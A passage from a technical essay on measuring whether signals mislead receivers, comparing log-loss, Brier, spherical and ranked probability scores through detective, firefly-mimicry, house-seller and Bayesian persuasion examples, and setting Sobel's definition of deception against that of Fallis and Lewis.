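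The detective's credence in the truth has gone from 1/7 to 1/4, so log-loss falls by log₂(7/4) = 0.807 bits. The spherical penalty also falls, from 0.771 to 0.684. But the Brier penalty rises from 54/49 = 1.102 to 18/16 = 1.125. The part for Tom falls by 0.172, but the part for the two innocent men rises by 0.195 in total, because (3/4)² is greater than 2 × (3/7)².

The effect can persist through a long investigation. Suppose the detective starts with the murderer and ten innocent suspects, considers each innocent suspect three times as likely to be guilty as the murderer, and clears the innocent suspects one by one.

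| Innocent suspects left | Credence in the murderer | Log-loss | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/31 | 4.954 bits | 1.030 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 4 bits | 1.055 |
| 2 | 1/7 | 2.807 bits | 1.102 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 2 bits | 1.125 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 bits | 0 |

By the Brier rule, the detective's beliefs get worse with every suspect cleared except the last.

This matters for deception because some deceptive-looking signals have the same structure. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating signal of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. At equilibrium, when the males' responses reflect how often each kind of female sends the signal, the signal rules out the possibility that no female is near and leaves the odds between mate and predator unchanged. Fallis and Lewis accept that a male who responds to a predator and is eaten was not misled, since the signal raised his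 credence that a predator was there. By the Brier rule, whether he was misled depends on his prior credences. The signal misled him if they were 1/7 for a predator, 3/7 for a mate and 3/7 for neither, but not if he considered mates three times as likely as predators and gave "neither" a credence above about 0.46.

### The dispute over elimination

Fallis and Lewis first published the elimination objection in 2016, and they regard it as fatal to the Brier rule as a measure of accuracy. They argue that ruling out false hypotheses is a large part of science, and that it is progress even if the truth is still improbable. They distinguish ruling out a false hypothesis from receiving misleading evidence, such as five heads in a row from a fair coin, which favour the false hypothesis of a bias toward heads over the truth. The alibi does not favour Dick over Tom, since it is equally probable whichever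 of them is guilty.

Dunn (2018), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, replies that true evidence can mislead people who hold the wrong background beliefs. Some of his examples depend on certain falsehoods being closer to the truth than others, but he also argues that how people spread credence over falsehoods matters in itself. The detective used to suspect the innocent men equally and now suspects only one of them. Lewis and Fallis grant for the sake of argument that this change is a drawback, but they object that the Brier rule gives it enough weight to cancel both the elimination of Harry and the increased credence that Tom did it.

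*Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness* challenges the claim that the alibi favours nobody. The alibi leaves the *ratio* of Tom's and Dick's credences unchanged, but the *difference* it makes is larger for Dick, whose credence rises by 0.321, than for Tom, whose credence rises by 0.107. Park proves that the Brier penalty never rises when the truth gains at least as many percentage points as each falsehood. The spherical rule fails this difference condition. If credences move from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.75, 0.25, 0) and the first state is true, the truth and the false second state both gain 0.05, but the spherical penalty rises from 0.047 to 0.051. Of the six rules Park compares, only log-loss over a single set of exclusive states meets both the ratio condition and the difference condition.

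Park also argues directly against ratios. In one example, someone draws a card from a full deck, and a lottery goes ahead only if the card is a heart. A woman holds a ticket with a 1/100 chance of winning if the lottery runs. Her credences are 1/400 that the card is a heart and she wins, 99/400 that it is a heart and she loses, 1/4 that it is a diamond and 1/2 that it is black. She learns that the card is not black, so her other three credences double. The card is a heart and she wins. Log-loss falls by 1 bit, as it would whatever the ticket's chance of winning, but the Brier penalty rises from 1.369 to 1.485. If her ticket had had a 1/2 chance of winning, the Brier penalty would have fallen. Park prefers a rule sensitive to this difference, because evidence seems to support a specific claim ("a heart, and I win") less than a vague one ("a diamond").

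The example shows that one can reasonably reject the ratio view. But how strongly evidence supports a claim differs from how accurate a person's beliefs are. The woman has learned something true, and her credence in what actually happened has doubled. Park falls back on a weaker elimination principle that every strictly proper rule satisfies. It applies only if the surviving states have equal credences, so it covers the shell game but not the murder.

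*Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress* (Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson, 2024) extends the objection from invented suspects to the history of science. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 counted against the theory that the Earth moves through a stationary ether, but did not distinguish between the theory that the Earth drags the ether along and the true theory, that there is no ether. If a scientist began with credences of 0.04 in no ether and 0.48 in each of the other theories, ruling out the stationary ether raises their Brier penalty from 1.38 to about 1.70. Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson find the same pattern in Semmelweis's work on childbed fever and Foucault's measurements of the speed of light, and calculate that a large region of possible priors produces it.

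One of their examples, about the studies that ruled out a link between vaccines and autism, fails because of a rounding error. The starting credences are 0.45 in the truth, 0.5 in a false rival and 0.05 in the vaccine hypothesis. They report that the Brier penalty rises from 0.555 to 0.562, but they rounded the new credences to two decimals. Without rounding, the penalty falls to 0.554. The example was meant to show that the problem does not require near-certainty in a falsehood. Starting credences of 0.40, 0.55 and 0.05 do show this, since the penalty then rises from 0.665 to 0.670.

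### One question or many

The log rule passes the elimination test only if we apply it to a single question with mutually exclusive answers, such as "Who did it?" We could instead treat "Tom did it", "Dick did it" and "Harry did it" as three separate propositions, score each one and add the scores. Philosophers do this to derive the laws of probability from accuracy, because they need rules that also apply to overlapping propositions and to credences that don't add up to 1. The summed log rule adds a penalty of −log₂ of the credence for each true proposition, and −log₂ of 1 minus the credence for each false one.

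This change makes the log rule vulnerable too. Suppose Tom is guilty and the detective's credences move from (1/13, 6/13, 6/13) to (1/7, 6/7, 0). Log-loss over the single question falls by 0.893 bits, but the summed penalty rises from 5.49 to 5.61 bits, because summing also penalizes the high credence in "Dick did it". The spherical rule also fails when summed, and the Brier rule fails either way, since its original form is already a sum.

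Lewis and Fallis prove that no rule avoids this if it is a sum of continuous penalties, is strictly proper, and treats truth and falsehood symmetrically. Such a rule must give a smaller total penalty to credences of 1/2 in each of two falsehoods than to a credence of 1 in one and 0 in the other. So a receiver with no credence in the truth scores worse by concentrating their credence on one falsehood than by dividing it between two. By continuity, this still holds if the receiver gives the truth a tiny credence, and moving from the divided state to the concentrated one is then a genuine elimination. In a 2016 draft of the same paper, Lewis and Fallis also tried a log rule that sums over true propositions only. It passes the elimination test, but it counts someone who is certain of everything as perfectly accurate.

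Log-loss over a single question has the same blind spot, so it needs credences that add up to 1. Experimenters can run into either problem without noticing. If they ask separately how likely each suspect is to be guilty and add up the three yes-or-no log-losses, they are using the summed rule. To use the single-question rule, they should ask for one distribution over the suspects, or rescale the answers to add up to 1, and then score only the credence in the suspect who is actually guilty.

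### Advantages and costs of log-loss

Log-loss depends only on the credence in the true state. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) cites a 1979 theorem by the statistician José Bernardo that, with more than two states, log-loss is the only proper rule with this property, apart from changes of scale. Log-loss also gives the same total whether we score a question as a whole or in stages, as *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) points out. Suppose a buyer has a credence of 0.5 that a house has a garage, and 0.4 that it has a garden if it has a garage. If it has both, the losses are 1 bit and 1.322 bits, which add up to the 2.322 bits for the joint credence of 0.2.

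The first drawback of log-loss is that its penalty has no limit, so a single receiver who gives the truth a credence of zero makes the average loss for a whole experiment infinite. This happens easily. People often answer "0%" when they mean "very unlikely", and a language model that never gives the right answer in ten samples has an estimated credence of zero. Tiny credences also have a large influence. If a credence in the truth falls from 0.001 to 0.000001, log-loss rises by almost 10 bits, while the Brier penalty with two states rises by only 0.004. Log-loss rises by less than that when the credence falls from 0.5 to 0.001.

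Researchers can set a floor, for example by treating any credence below 0.01 as 0.01. The worst possible loss is then 6.64 bits, compared with 9.97 bits for a floor of 0.001. Researchers should report the floor they use, because it partly determines any average that includes many confident errors.

Log-loss also ignores how credence is spread over the false states. Suppose Tom plants evidence that shifts all the suspicion of Harry onto Dick, so the detective's credences go from (1/7, 3/7, 3/7) to (1/7, 6/7, 0). Log-loss does not change, though Tom has framed an innocent man. The Brier penalty rises by 0.367 and the spherical penalty by 0.065. This is a serious gap for studying deception, because a liar often needs to make one particular falsehood convincing without making the truth seem any less likely.

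### Scores as average losses from decisions

A 1989 theorem by the statistician Mark Schervish helps in choosing a measure. Levinstein uses it to interpret a proper score as the loss a person can expect from acting on a credence, averaged over the decisions they might face.

In his example, Alice is deciding whether to take an umbrella. If it rains, she is 3 units worse off without it than with it, and if it stays dry, she is 2 units worse off with it than without it. She should take it if her credence in rain is above 2/5. The decision depends only on which side of 2/5 her credence falls, so 0.41 is as good as 0.99. Scoring her credence by this one decision therefore gives a rule that is proper but not strictly proper.

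Now suppose Alice does not know which decisions she will face. Each has a threshold q, above which she should act as if it will rain. Let m(q) be the weight of decisions with that threshold, which combines how likely they are with how much is at stake. Her expected losses from a credence of c are

if it rains: ∫ from c to 1 of (1 − q) m(q) dq

if it stays dry: ∫ from 0 to c of q m(q) dq

If it rains, she makes the wrong choice in every decision whose threshold is above her credence, and if it stays dry, in every decision whose threshold is below it. Schervish showed that weighting these errors always gives a proper rule, and that practically every proper rule for a single proposition comes from some choice of weights.

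Weighting all thresholds equally gives the Brier rule. Weighting each threshold q by 1/[q(1 − q)] gives log-loss, apart from the base of the logarithm, so decisions with thresholds near 0.01 or 0.99 count about 25 times as much as those near 0.5. The spherical rule gives the most weight to thresholds near 0.5. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) derives the same factors as the penalty for a small forecasting error.

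Levinstein's examples show that none of the three measures fits every case. To someone buying fire insurance, it matters a great deal whether the risk of a house fire is 0.01 or 0.0001, as log-loss implies, but whether it is one in a million or one in ten million won't change what they do. Most decisions about rain depend on whether it is more likely than not, so the spherical rule is a better approximation there.

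The weights also affect which sender counts as more informative. Suppose one sender always gives a tip that is right three quarters of the time, while another reveals the truth one time in five and otherwise says nothing. On average, neither misleads a receiver who starts at 0.5 and updates correctly. The second sender improves the receiver's accuracy more by log-loss (0.2 bits against 0.189), but the first improves it more by the Brier rule (0.125 against 0.1).

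This interpretation also makes the Brier rule's result in the murder case easier to understand. Suppose the detective arrests anyone whose guilt they assign a credence above 0.7. The detective arrests nobody before hearing the alibi and arrests Dick after hearing it. The alibi is true and helps the inquiry, but acting on the resulting beliefs does harm. Lewis and Fallis have the better argument if the question is whether the detective is closer to solving the murder. The Brier rule is more informative about what might happen if the detective has to act now.

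### Which rule to use

Arguments from first principles have not settled which measure to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* covers two sets of axioms that single out the Brier rule and another that allows every continuous, additive, strictly proper rule. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) finds no clear criterion for preferring one proper rule to another. The table shows the change in the receiver's accuracy under each rule for several cases, with a plus sign for an increase.

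| Case | Log-loss (bits) | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty cup in the shell game | +0.585 | +0.167 | +0.130 |
| Alibi clears Harry | +0.807 | −0.023 | +0.087 |
| Tom frames Dick | 0 | −0.367 | −0.065 |
| Park's case, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.75, 0.25, 0) | +0.100 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Credulous receiver of the bridge inspector's reports, on average | −0.672 | +0.010 | +0.045 |

The last row shows that the rules can give different results even with only two states. With two states, they always give the same answer about whether a single signal misled, but they can differ in how they weigh several small gains against one large loss.

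Log-loss over a single question is a good default for tracking an inquiry, dividing credit among the turns of a conversation, or comparing a receiver's gains with the information in the messages. It requires credences that add up to 1 and are never exactly zero. The Brier rule is safer for credences that people state in round numbers or that researchers estimate from a few samples, and it can detect a sender who builds up one particular falsehood. The spherical rule can also detect this and passes the elimination test, so it is a useful third measure when the other two give conflicting results. If the receiver faces a known decision, the loss from that decision is more relevant than any of these three rules. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) explains that every decision problem generates its own proper rule.

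Researchers should choose the main rule before they see the results, then recompute the scores with at least one other. If a signal raised the receiver's credence in the truth and in no falsehood, the receiver became more accurate by all three rules. For the remaining signals, it is worth reporting how many scores change sign with the rule, and whether the sender's average does. The inspector's effect on the credulous receiver, for example, is better described as "misleading by log-loss, slightly informative by the Brier rule" than by either half alone, because readers can then see that the harm comes from rare, confident errors.

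## Choosing what to compare the signal with

Each accuracy gain so far has compared the receiver's credences after a signal with the prior, but other comparisons are possible. If b(x) is the credence in the true state x under the chosen baseline, then

gain over the baseline = log₂ [q₁(x) / b(x)]

For one receiver in one situation, changing the baseline shifts every message's score by the same number of bits. The messages keep the same ranking, but a score can change sign, so a message may count as misleading under one baseline and informative under another.

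### The prior, silence and the best available message

Suppose half of all houses have a garage. Of the sellers who have one, 50% say "garage", 40% say only "parking available" and 10% don't mention parking. Of the sellers without one, 60% say "parking available" and 40% don't mention parking. A buyer who knows these percentages has a credence that the house has a garage of 1 after "garage", 0.4 after "parking available" and 0.2 if the seller doesn't mention parking. Now suppose a seller with a garage says "parking available".

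| Baseline | Credence in the garage under the baseline | Gain from "parking available" |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.5 | −0.322 bits |
| Silence | 0.2 | +1 bit |
| Best available message, "garage" | 1 | −1.322 bits |

The prior is the right baseline for finding out whether the buyer's beliefs got worse, and silence is the right one for finding out whether the seller should have kept quiet. These baselines are the same only if silence is equally common in every state or receivers don't update on it. Here buyers have learned that sellers with garages usually mention parking, so the seller's silence would leave them with less accurate beliefs than they started with.

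The third baseline is the highest credence the receiver could have had in the truth after any message available to the sender. A score against this baseline is zero if no other message would have done better. Otherwise it is negative, and its size measures how far the sender fell short.

Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, argues against using the prior as the baseline. Suppose a house has a garage, but the buyer distrusts sellers so much that their credence in the garage falls from 0.5 to 0.3 whatever the seller says. Compared with the prior, every message misleads this buyer, even the truth. Sobel considers it a shortcoming that the seller's choice of words makes no difference and that the seller cannot avoid misleading. These results arise only when the receiver misjudges the sender. A receiver who updates correctly on the sender's habits never loses accuracy on average in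 any state, so in each state at least one of the sender's messages must leave the receiver's beliefs at least as accurate as before.

### Sobel's definition of deception

Sobel, an economist, compares messages only with one another. He also distinguishes lying, deception and damage, which people often confuse. A lie is a message whose accepted meaning excludes the true state. Deception concerns the receiver's beliefs, and damage concerns the receiver's payoff. A glowing letter of recommendation may contain lies without deceiving anyone if every reader discounts it correctly.

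Let q_m be the receiver's credences after message m, and q_n the credences after another message n that the sender could have sent. Message m is deceptive if, for some such n,

q_m = p × q_n + (1 − p) × f

where p is at least 0 and less than 1, f is any distribution that gives the true state a probability of zero, and q_n gives the true state some credence. The beliefs after m are then a blend of the beliefs after n and beliefs that rule out the truth.

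Suppose there are three states and the second is true. The credences (1/2, 1/2, 0) are an equal blend of (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), so a message that produces them is deceptive if the sender could have revealed the true state. The definition requires q_n to give the truth some credence so that it does not count senders as deceptive when the receiver would never believe them. No one can deceive a receiver who ignores all messages, and Sobel proves that a sender with finitely many messages always has a strategy that is not deceptive.

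His Proposition 2 puts the same test in terms of ratios. If m and n lead to different beliefs, the test is whether

q_m(x) / q_n(x) = the smallest value of q_m(s) / q_n(s) over all states s with q_n(s) > 0

In other words, the odds of the truth against each false state are no better after m than after n, and are worse against at least one. In the murder case, Harry's alibi moves the detective's credences in Tom (the murderer), Dick and Harry from (1/7, 3/7, 3/7) to (1/4, 3/4, 0). The first set is a weighted average of the second, with weight 4/7, and certainty that Harry did it, with weight 3/7. A witness who could have supplied the alibi but kept quiet, leaving the detective's credences unchanged, has deceived the detective in Sobel's sense.

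Sobel has a stronger version too. Message m is strongly deceptive if an available n leads to different beliefs and

q_n = p × q_m + (1 − p) × certainty in the true state

for some p from 0 up to but not including 1. Sending n instead of m would have moved the receiver in a straight line toward the truth, shrinking the credence in every false state by the same proportion. With two states, the two versions are equivalent. With more, strong deception is unusual unless the sender can disclose everything. If full disclosure is available, p = 0 satisfies the formula, and every message that leaves any doubt is strongly deceptive.

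### When deception does damage

A message is damaging if another available message would have given the receiver a higher payoff in the actual state. Sobel links damaging messages to the two kinds of deception, assuming that the receiver responds optimally and that the sender affects the receiver only through messages.

Proposition 6 covers receivers who have exactly one right act for each state, and who earn a prize if they choose it and nothing otherwise. Such a receiver chooses the act that is right for the state with the highest product of prize and credence. If the true state has the highest product after m, it also does after n, because its odds against every other state are at least as good. (Sobel resolves ties in the receiver's favour.) So whenever m is deceptive, the receiver would have done at least as well with some other message. If m is not deceptive, there are prizes for which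 m leads to the right act and no message that produces different beliefs does.

The guarantee fails for receivers who can hedge or wait, such as the detective who arrests a suspect only when the credence in that suspect's guilt is above 0.7. Revealing the alibi gets Dick arrested, so withholding it is deceptive in Sobel's sense but gives the better outcome.

In Proposition 7, a message m is "influentially deceptive" if it is strongly deceptive and no act that is best after m is also best after n. Such a message does damage whatever the receiver's preferences are. The beliefs after n differ from those after m only by putting more weight on the truth, so if that extra weight changes the receiver's choice, the new act must be better for the receiver in the true state. Sobel also shows that only influentially deceptive messages do damage under all preferences.

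The argument also applies to accuracy scores, because stating a credence that someone will score is a decision. A strongly deceptive message therefore scores worse than its alternative under every strictly proper scoring rule. Where this test applies, using log-loss instead of the Brier rule does not change the result.

### A partial ordering

Sobel's definition gives a partial ordering of beliefs, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. In the murder case, planted evidence moves the credences from (1/7, 3/7, 3/7) to (1/7, 6/7, 0). The odds of the truth worsen against Dick and improve against Harry, so neither set of beliefs is a blend of the other with falsehood. If the choice is between planting the evidence and doing nothing, neither option is deceptive under the definition. A numerical score puts every pair in order or gives a tie, by weighing worse odds against one falsehood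 against better odds against another. The rules weigh these differently, so they disagree.

The definition also doesn't measure how deceptive a message is, but log-loss can. Because f gives the truth no credence, p equals q_m(x)/q_n(x), and −log₂ p is the number of bits by which m falls short of n. The equal blend above has p = 1/2, a shortfall of 1 bit. Every message that is deceptive in Sobel's sense has a shortfall, but a message can have one without being deceptive. For example, a message that leaves a credence of 0.4 in the truth falls short of one that leaves 0.5, but if it rules out a falsehood that the other message would have left possible, Sobel's test doesn't rank them.

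### Withholding

Suppose a receiver starts with credences (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the second state is true, and a message moves the credences to (1/2, 1/2, 0), as the empty cup does in the shell game. The receiver gains 0.585 bits relative to the prior but is still 1 bit short of full disclosure. For Sobel, the message is deceptive if the sender could have sent a more revealing one, such as one that names the true state. It is not deceptive if the only alternatives were silence, which leaves the prior in place, and a message that rules out the truth.

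Sobel accepts that, by his definition, telling part of the truth is deceptive when the sender could have told all of it. This can happen even in "disclosure games", in which senders may withhold information but not make false claims. Deception may be the only equilibrium outcome, for instance when receivers can't be sure that the sender knows anything. A sender can also deceive without a bad motive, as when a doctor withholds the details of a terminal diagnosis to spare the patient. Sobel finds support in the US Federal Trade Commission's policy on deception, under which omitting information may be deceptive, though the Commission also requires a material effect on a reasonable consumer.

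Fallis and Lewis disagree. They call preventing someone from learning more "keeping someone in the dark", a phrase from the philosopher Thomas Carson, and reserve "deceiving" for signals that leave the receiver worse off than before. They acknowledge that several writers on deception, including Fallis in earlier work, have taken the opposite view. Birch (2019) adds in *Altruistic Deception* that a sender may give partial information because it has too few signals to distinguish every state. Sobel's definition handles that case correctly, since a signal that doesn't exist is not an available alternative.

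Sobel's baseline is harder to apply when the sender has too many alternatives. A house seller who can use a whole language could always mention one more fact. If the states describe the house in full detail, every ordinary sales conversation is strongly deceptive, and the shortfall mostly measures how much there is to know about a house. The baseline becomes useful only after someone has limited the alternatives, for example to answers to the buyer's question that are similar in length.

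Another difficulty is that the definition depends on how the receiver would interpret messages that nobody sends, and the sender's habits don't determine that. In one of Sobel's examples, all types of sender send the same message, and the receiver would take any other message as proof of a particular state. The sender in that state is then deceptive for sending the same message as the others. If the receiver had planned to ignore unexpected messages, nobody would have been deceptive, even though everyone would have behaved the same way.

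"Misled" and "kept in the dark" describe different comparisons, and a researcher can report both. The gain over the prior shows whether the receiver's beliefs became less accurate, and the shortfall shows how much more accurate the sender could have made them. A researcher who reports only one figure can't show the difference between a seller who lied and one who told only part of the truth.

### The firefly that stops misleading

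The *Photuris* firefly's imitation of the *Photinus* mating signal is a standard example of animal deception. But as the *Photinus* males adapt, the signal stops counting as misleading under the prior baseline. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* gives a numerical example. A male approaching a new area assigns a credence of 1/3 to a mate, 1/6 to a predator and 1/2 to neither. At first only mates flash, so a flash makes him certain of a mate. When the first mimic flashes, his credence in a predator falls from 1/6 to 0, and his log-loss becomes infinite.

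Suppose that mates always flash and that the males' responses have adapted to a share k of predators flashing. A flash then justifies a credence in a predator of

(k/6) / (1/3 + k/6) = k / (2 + k)

| Share of predators that flash | Credence in a predator after a flash | Gain if it is a predator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −∞ |
| 0.1 | 0.048 | −1.807 bits |
| 0.4 | 0.167 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.333 | +1 bit |

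The last row is the equilibrium at which, according to Fallis and Lewis, the signal no longer misleads and therefore no longer deceives. Their conclusion assumes that predators flash as reliably as mates do. If fewer than 40% of predators mimic the signal, each flash from a predator still misleads the males, even if the males' responses match the true frequencies exactly.

Fallis and Lewis mention two ways to avoid their conclusion. The first is to drop the requirement that a misleading signal makes beliefs less accurate, but then a player who turns over an empty cup might count as misled. The second is to count preventing someone from becoming better informed as deception. They reject this second option for the reasons above.

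Changing the baseline is a version of the second. A comment on the online essay points out that the predator could have corrected the male's beliefs by sending any other signal. If males would recognise a predator from a different flash, mimicry falls 1.585 bits short of that flash, and Sobel's test classifies it as strongly deceptive. Comparing mimicry with silence gives the opposite result. When every mate and every predator flashes, darkness means that the area is empty, so a predator that stayed dark would leave the male with no credence in the truth.

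Another objection in the comment is that the score uses only the male's credence in a predator, although his behaviour depends on his credence in a mate. The true answer to "Is there a mate here?" is no, and the flash lowers his credence in that answer from 2/3 to 1/3. The flash therefore loses 1 bit on this question, despite gaining 1 bit on the three-way question. This loss better explains why the signal seems deceptive, because the male flies toward the light to find a mate.

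Another example in the same discussion avoids the complication of evolutionary history. A seeker thinks an object is equally likely to be north, east, south or west. Two thirds of witnesses name the right direction, and the rest name the opposite one. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". The seeker's credence in the north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, a gain of 0.415 bits, but the credence in the south rises to 2/3 and the seeker walks the wrong way. If the witness had said "north", the credence in the north would have been 2/3. Compared with that message, "south" loses 1 bit and is strongly deceptive.

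Other responses use the signal's content instead of the receiver's credences. The essay reports a proposal by Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett to fix a signal's meaning by the cases in which sender and receiver have a common interest. The firefly's flash then means "mate", and a predator that sends it is sending a false signal. Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, hold that a deceptive trait has the function of causing a false representation in the receiver by partly copying something else. They agree that hiding the truth is not enough for deception. Monarch and viceroy butterflies look alike and both taste bad, so a predator that can't tell them apart is missing information but has not been deceived. The predatory firefly's flash is deceptive because its function is to make a male represent a mate where there is none.

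Birch objects that biologists treat the firefly as a core example of deception, so a definition that excludes it is of little use to them. He looks at why the receiver responds. The male approaches because approaching has benefited males when the flash came from a mate, and the flash raises the probability that a mate is present. Selection has maintained the predator's signal because males respond in this way. The flash is therefore deceptive, regardless of its effect on the overall accuracy of the male's beliefs. Fallis and Lewis later changed their position, and in *Animal deception and the content of signals* they propose a new account of content on which mimicry misleads and deceives.

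### Hiding information and randomising

*Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation* (Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel, 2026) distinguishes withholding from misinforming without requiring a baseline. It studies Bayesian persuasion, a model in which the sender announces a rule for choosing messages and must follow it. The receiver knows the rule, updates correctly and tries to guess the state.

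They define "truthful information hiding" as a rule that assigns one message to each state but uses the same message for at least two states. Under a "misinformation policy", the sender randomises between two or more messages in at least one state, and also uses at least one of those messages in another state.

This distinction fits the prior baseline closely. A sender who only hides information always sends the message in the true state, and so at least as often as overall. By log-loss, hiding therefore cannot mislead a correct receiver. Misleading one requires randomisation, though randomisation does not always mislead. For example, if all predators in a firefly population flash, they are hiding information. If only half of them flash, the policy counts as misinformation, although each flash still raises the male's credence in the truth.

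Kazıklı and colleagues also work out when each policy is best for the sender. The sender does best by revealing everything if its interests are identical to the receiver's, and nothing if they are directly opposed. One of these extremes is also best whenever the sender's expected payoff varies continuously with the receiver's credences. Randomising is best when a small change in credence can change the receiver's guess and the sender cares what the guess is.

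Suppose 30% of houses have a garage and a seller always wants the buyer to guess "garage". The buyer makes that guess 30% of the time under full disclosure and never if the seller says nothing. The seller does best by saying "garage" for every house that has one and for 3/7 of those that don't. A buyer who hears "garage" then has a credence of exactly 1/2 that the house has one, and in the model an indifferent receiver makes the guess the sender prefers. The buyer therefore guesses "garage" 60% of the time and is wrong in half of those cases.

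Each false "garage" makes the buyer's beliefs 0.485 bits less accurate than the prior. The policy as a whole still makes them 0.281 bits more accurate on average, because a true "garage" adds 0.737 bits and "no garage" adds 0.515. Full disclosure would add 0.6 bits more than this policy does on average. The buyer's guesses are right 70% of the time, the same as if the seller had said nothing.

Forbidding randomisation can leave the receiver with less information. Kazıklı and colleagues find that some senders who prefer wrong guesses in both states would reveal nothing if they had to use a single message for each state. If such a sender gains more from a wrong guess in the more common state than in the less common one, it does better with a randomised policy, which gives the receiver some information.

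## Scoring partial truths

"Partial truth" can mean several things. Suppose a house has three bedrooms and a garage but no garden. "It has at least two bedrooms" is true but incomplete, "it has four bedrooms" is false but close to the truth, and "it has a garage and a garden" is right on one point and wrong on another. Log-loss scores incomplete statements sensibly but ignores how close a false statement is to the truth. For mixed messages, the total score depends on which questions the scorer counts and how heavily.

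### True but incomplete statements

A credulous receiver who hears a true statement E rules out every state in which E is false. If the receiver's credence in E was q₀(E), they divide each of the remaining credences by q₀(E) so that the total is 1 again. The true state always survives, so

accuracy gain = log₂ [q₁(x) / q₀(x)] = −log₂ q₀(E)

A credence cannot exceed 1, so the gain is never negative. Suppose a buyer starts with a credence of 0.2 in each number of bedrooms from one to five.

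| True statement | Credence in it beforehand | Gain | Remaining log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Between one and five bedrooms" | 1 | 0 | 2.322 bits |
| "At least two" | 0.8 | 0.322 bits | 2 bits |
| "Three or four" | 0.4 | 1.322 bits | 1 bit |
| "Three" | 0.2 | 2.322 bits | 0 |

A vague statement never earns more than an exact one that implies it, because the vague one was at least as probable beforehand.

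The spherical rule also never counts a true statement as a loss here. The Brier rule can, and the dispute over clearing innocent suspects is about such cases. Even log-loss guarantees this only when it scores beliefs about the full state and the receiver takes the words literally. The same statement can mislead on a narrower question, and a buyer who wonders why the seller said only "at least two" may wrongly conclude that there are exactly two.

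### False statements close to the truth

One message might leave the buyer torn between two and four bedrooms, with credences of (0, 0.45, 0.1, 0.45, 0), and another might leave the buyer torn between one and five, with (0.45, 0, 0.1, 0, 0.45). We can call these the near and far beliefs. Both messages halve the credence in the true number, so both lose 1 bit. The Brier and spherical rules also give them equal scores, because neither rule depends on the order of the states.

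The ranked probability score, which Epstein proposed in 1969, does use the order. It replaces "How many bedrooms?" with a series of yes-or-no questions: "At most one?", "At most two?" and so on. It then adds up the squared errors:

ranked probability score = sum over k of [Q(k) − T(k)]²

Q(k) is the buyer's total credence in k bedrooms or fewer. T(k) is 1 if the true number is k or fewer, and 0 otherwise.

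| Question | True answer | Near beliefs | Far beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one? | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| At most two? | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| At most three? | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| At most four? | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |

Each error of 0.45 adds 0.2025 to the score, so the near beliefs, with two such errors, score 0.405, and the far beliefs, with four, score 0.81. A buyer who is certain of a wrong number gets a penalty equal to that number's distance from the truth, which is 1 for "four" and 2 for "five".

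The next table adds a simpler measure, the average distance between the true number and the numbers the buyer considers possible, weighted by credence.

| Credences for one to five bedrooms | Log-loss (bits) | Brier | Ranked probability | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), the prior | 2.322 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| (0, 0.45, 0.1, 0.45, 0), near | 3.322 | 1.215 | 0.405 | 0.9 |
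| (0.45, 0, 0.1, 0, 0.45), far | 3.322 | 1.215 | 0.81 | 1.8 |
| (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) | ∞ | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) | ∞ | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The message that produced the near beliefs did almost no harm according to the ranked probability score, and it even helped according to average distance. The ranked probability score is strictly proper, but average distance is improper because it adds up the errors on the same yes-or-no questions without squaring them, so it can give a sender credit for exaggerating.

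In *Scoring in Context*, Douven recommends the ranked probability score when some false answers are closer to the truth than others. He divides it by the number of states minus one so that it lies between 0 and 1, with lower scores being better. In his example, three teachers all give a credence of 0.4 to the truth, that a student will get a C. David puts most of the rest on a B, Emma puts most of it on an A, and Frank splits it evenly. Log-loss ranks them equally and the Brier rule ranks Frank first, but the ranked probability score puts David first with 0.185, then Frank with 0.225 and Emma with 0.305. If A, B and C were candidates in an election, neither loser would be closer to the truth than the other, so there would be no reason to prefer David.

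The score measures distance by counting steps, so it depends on how the researcher divides the scale. Inserting a grade of C+ between B and C raises David's penalty from 0.185 to 0.243, even if he gives the new grade no credence. Where the steps are unequal, a researcher can weight each yes-or-no question by the size of the gap it covers. The score stays strictly proper as long as every weight is positive and fixed in advance.

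### The dispute over truthlikeness

Philosophers call closeness to the truth "truthlikeness" or "verisimilitude". They want a theory of it partly to explain how science can progress from one false theory to a better one, as from Copernicus's circular orbits to Kepler's ellipses. Karl Popper proposed that a theory is closer to the truth if it implies more truths and no more falsehoods. This definition fails because adding a truth to a false theory always adds a falsehood too. The added falsehood is the new truth joined by "and" to a falsehood the theory already implied. Under Popper's definition, therefore, no false theory is closer to the truth than any other.

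Oddie shows in *What Accuracy Could Not Be* that a similar problem affects scores for credences. Suppose tomorrow will be hot and rainy. "Hot and dry" seems closer to the truth than "cold and dry", which is wrong on both counts. But the four possible kinds of weather combine into 15 propositions, excluding the contradiction, and someone who is certain of any one of the three false kinds is wrong about exactly 8 of them. Someone who expects cold and dry weather is right, for instance, that it will be hot if and only if it rains. A score can favour "hot and dry" only by giving some propositions more weight than others, as Greaves and Wallace suggested.

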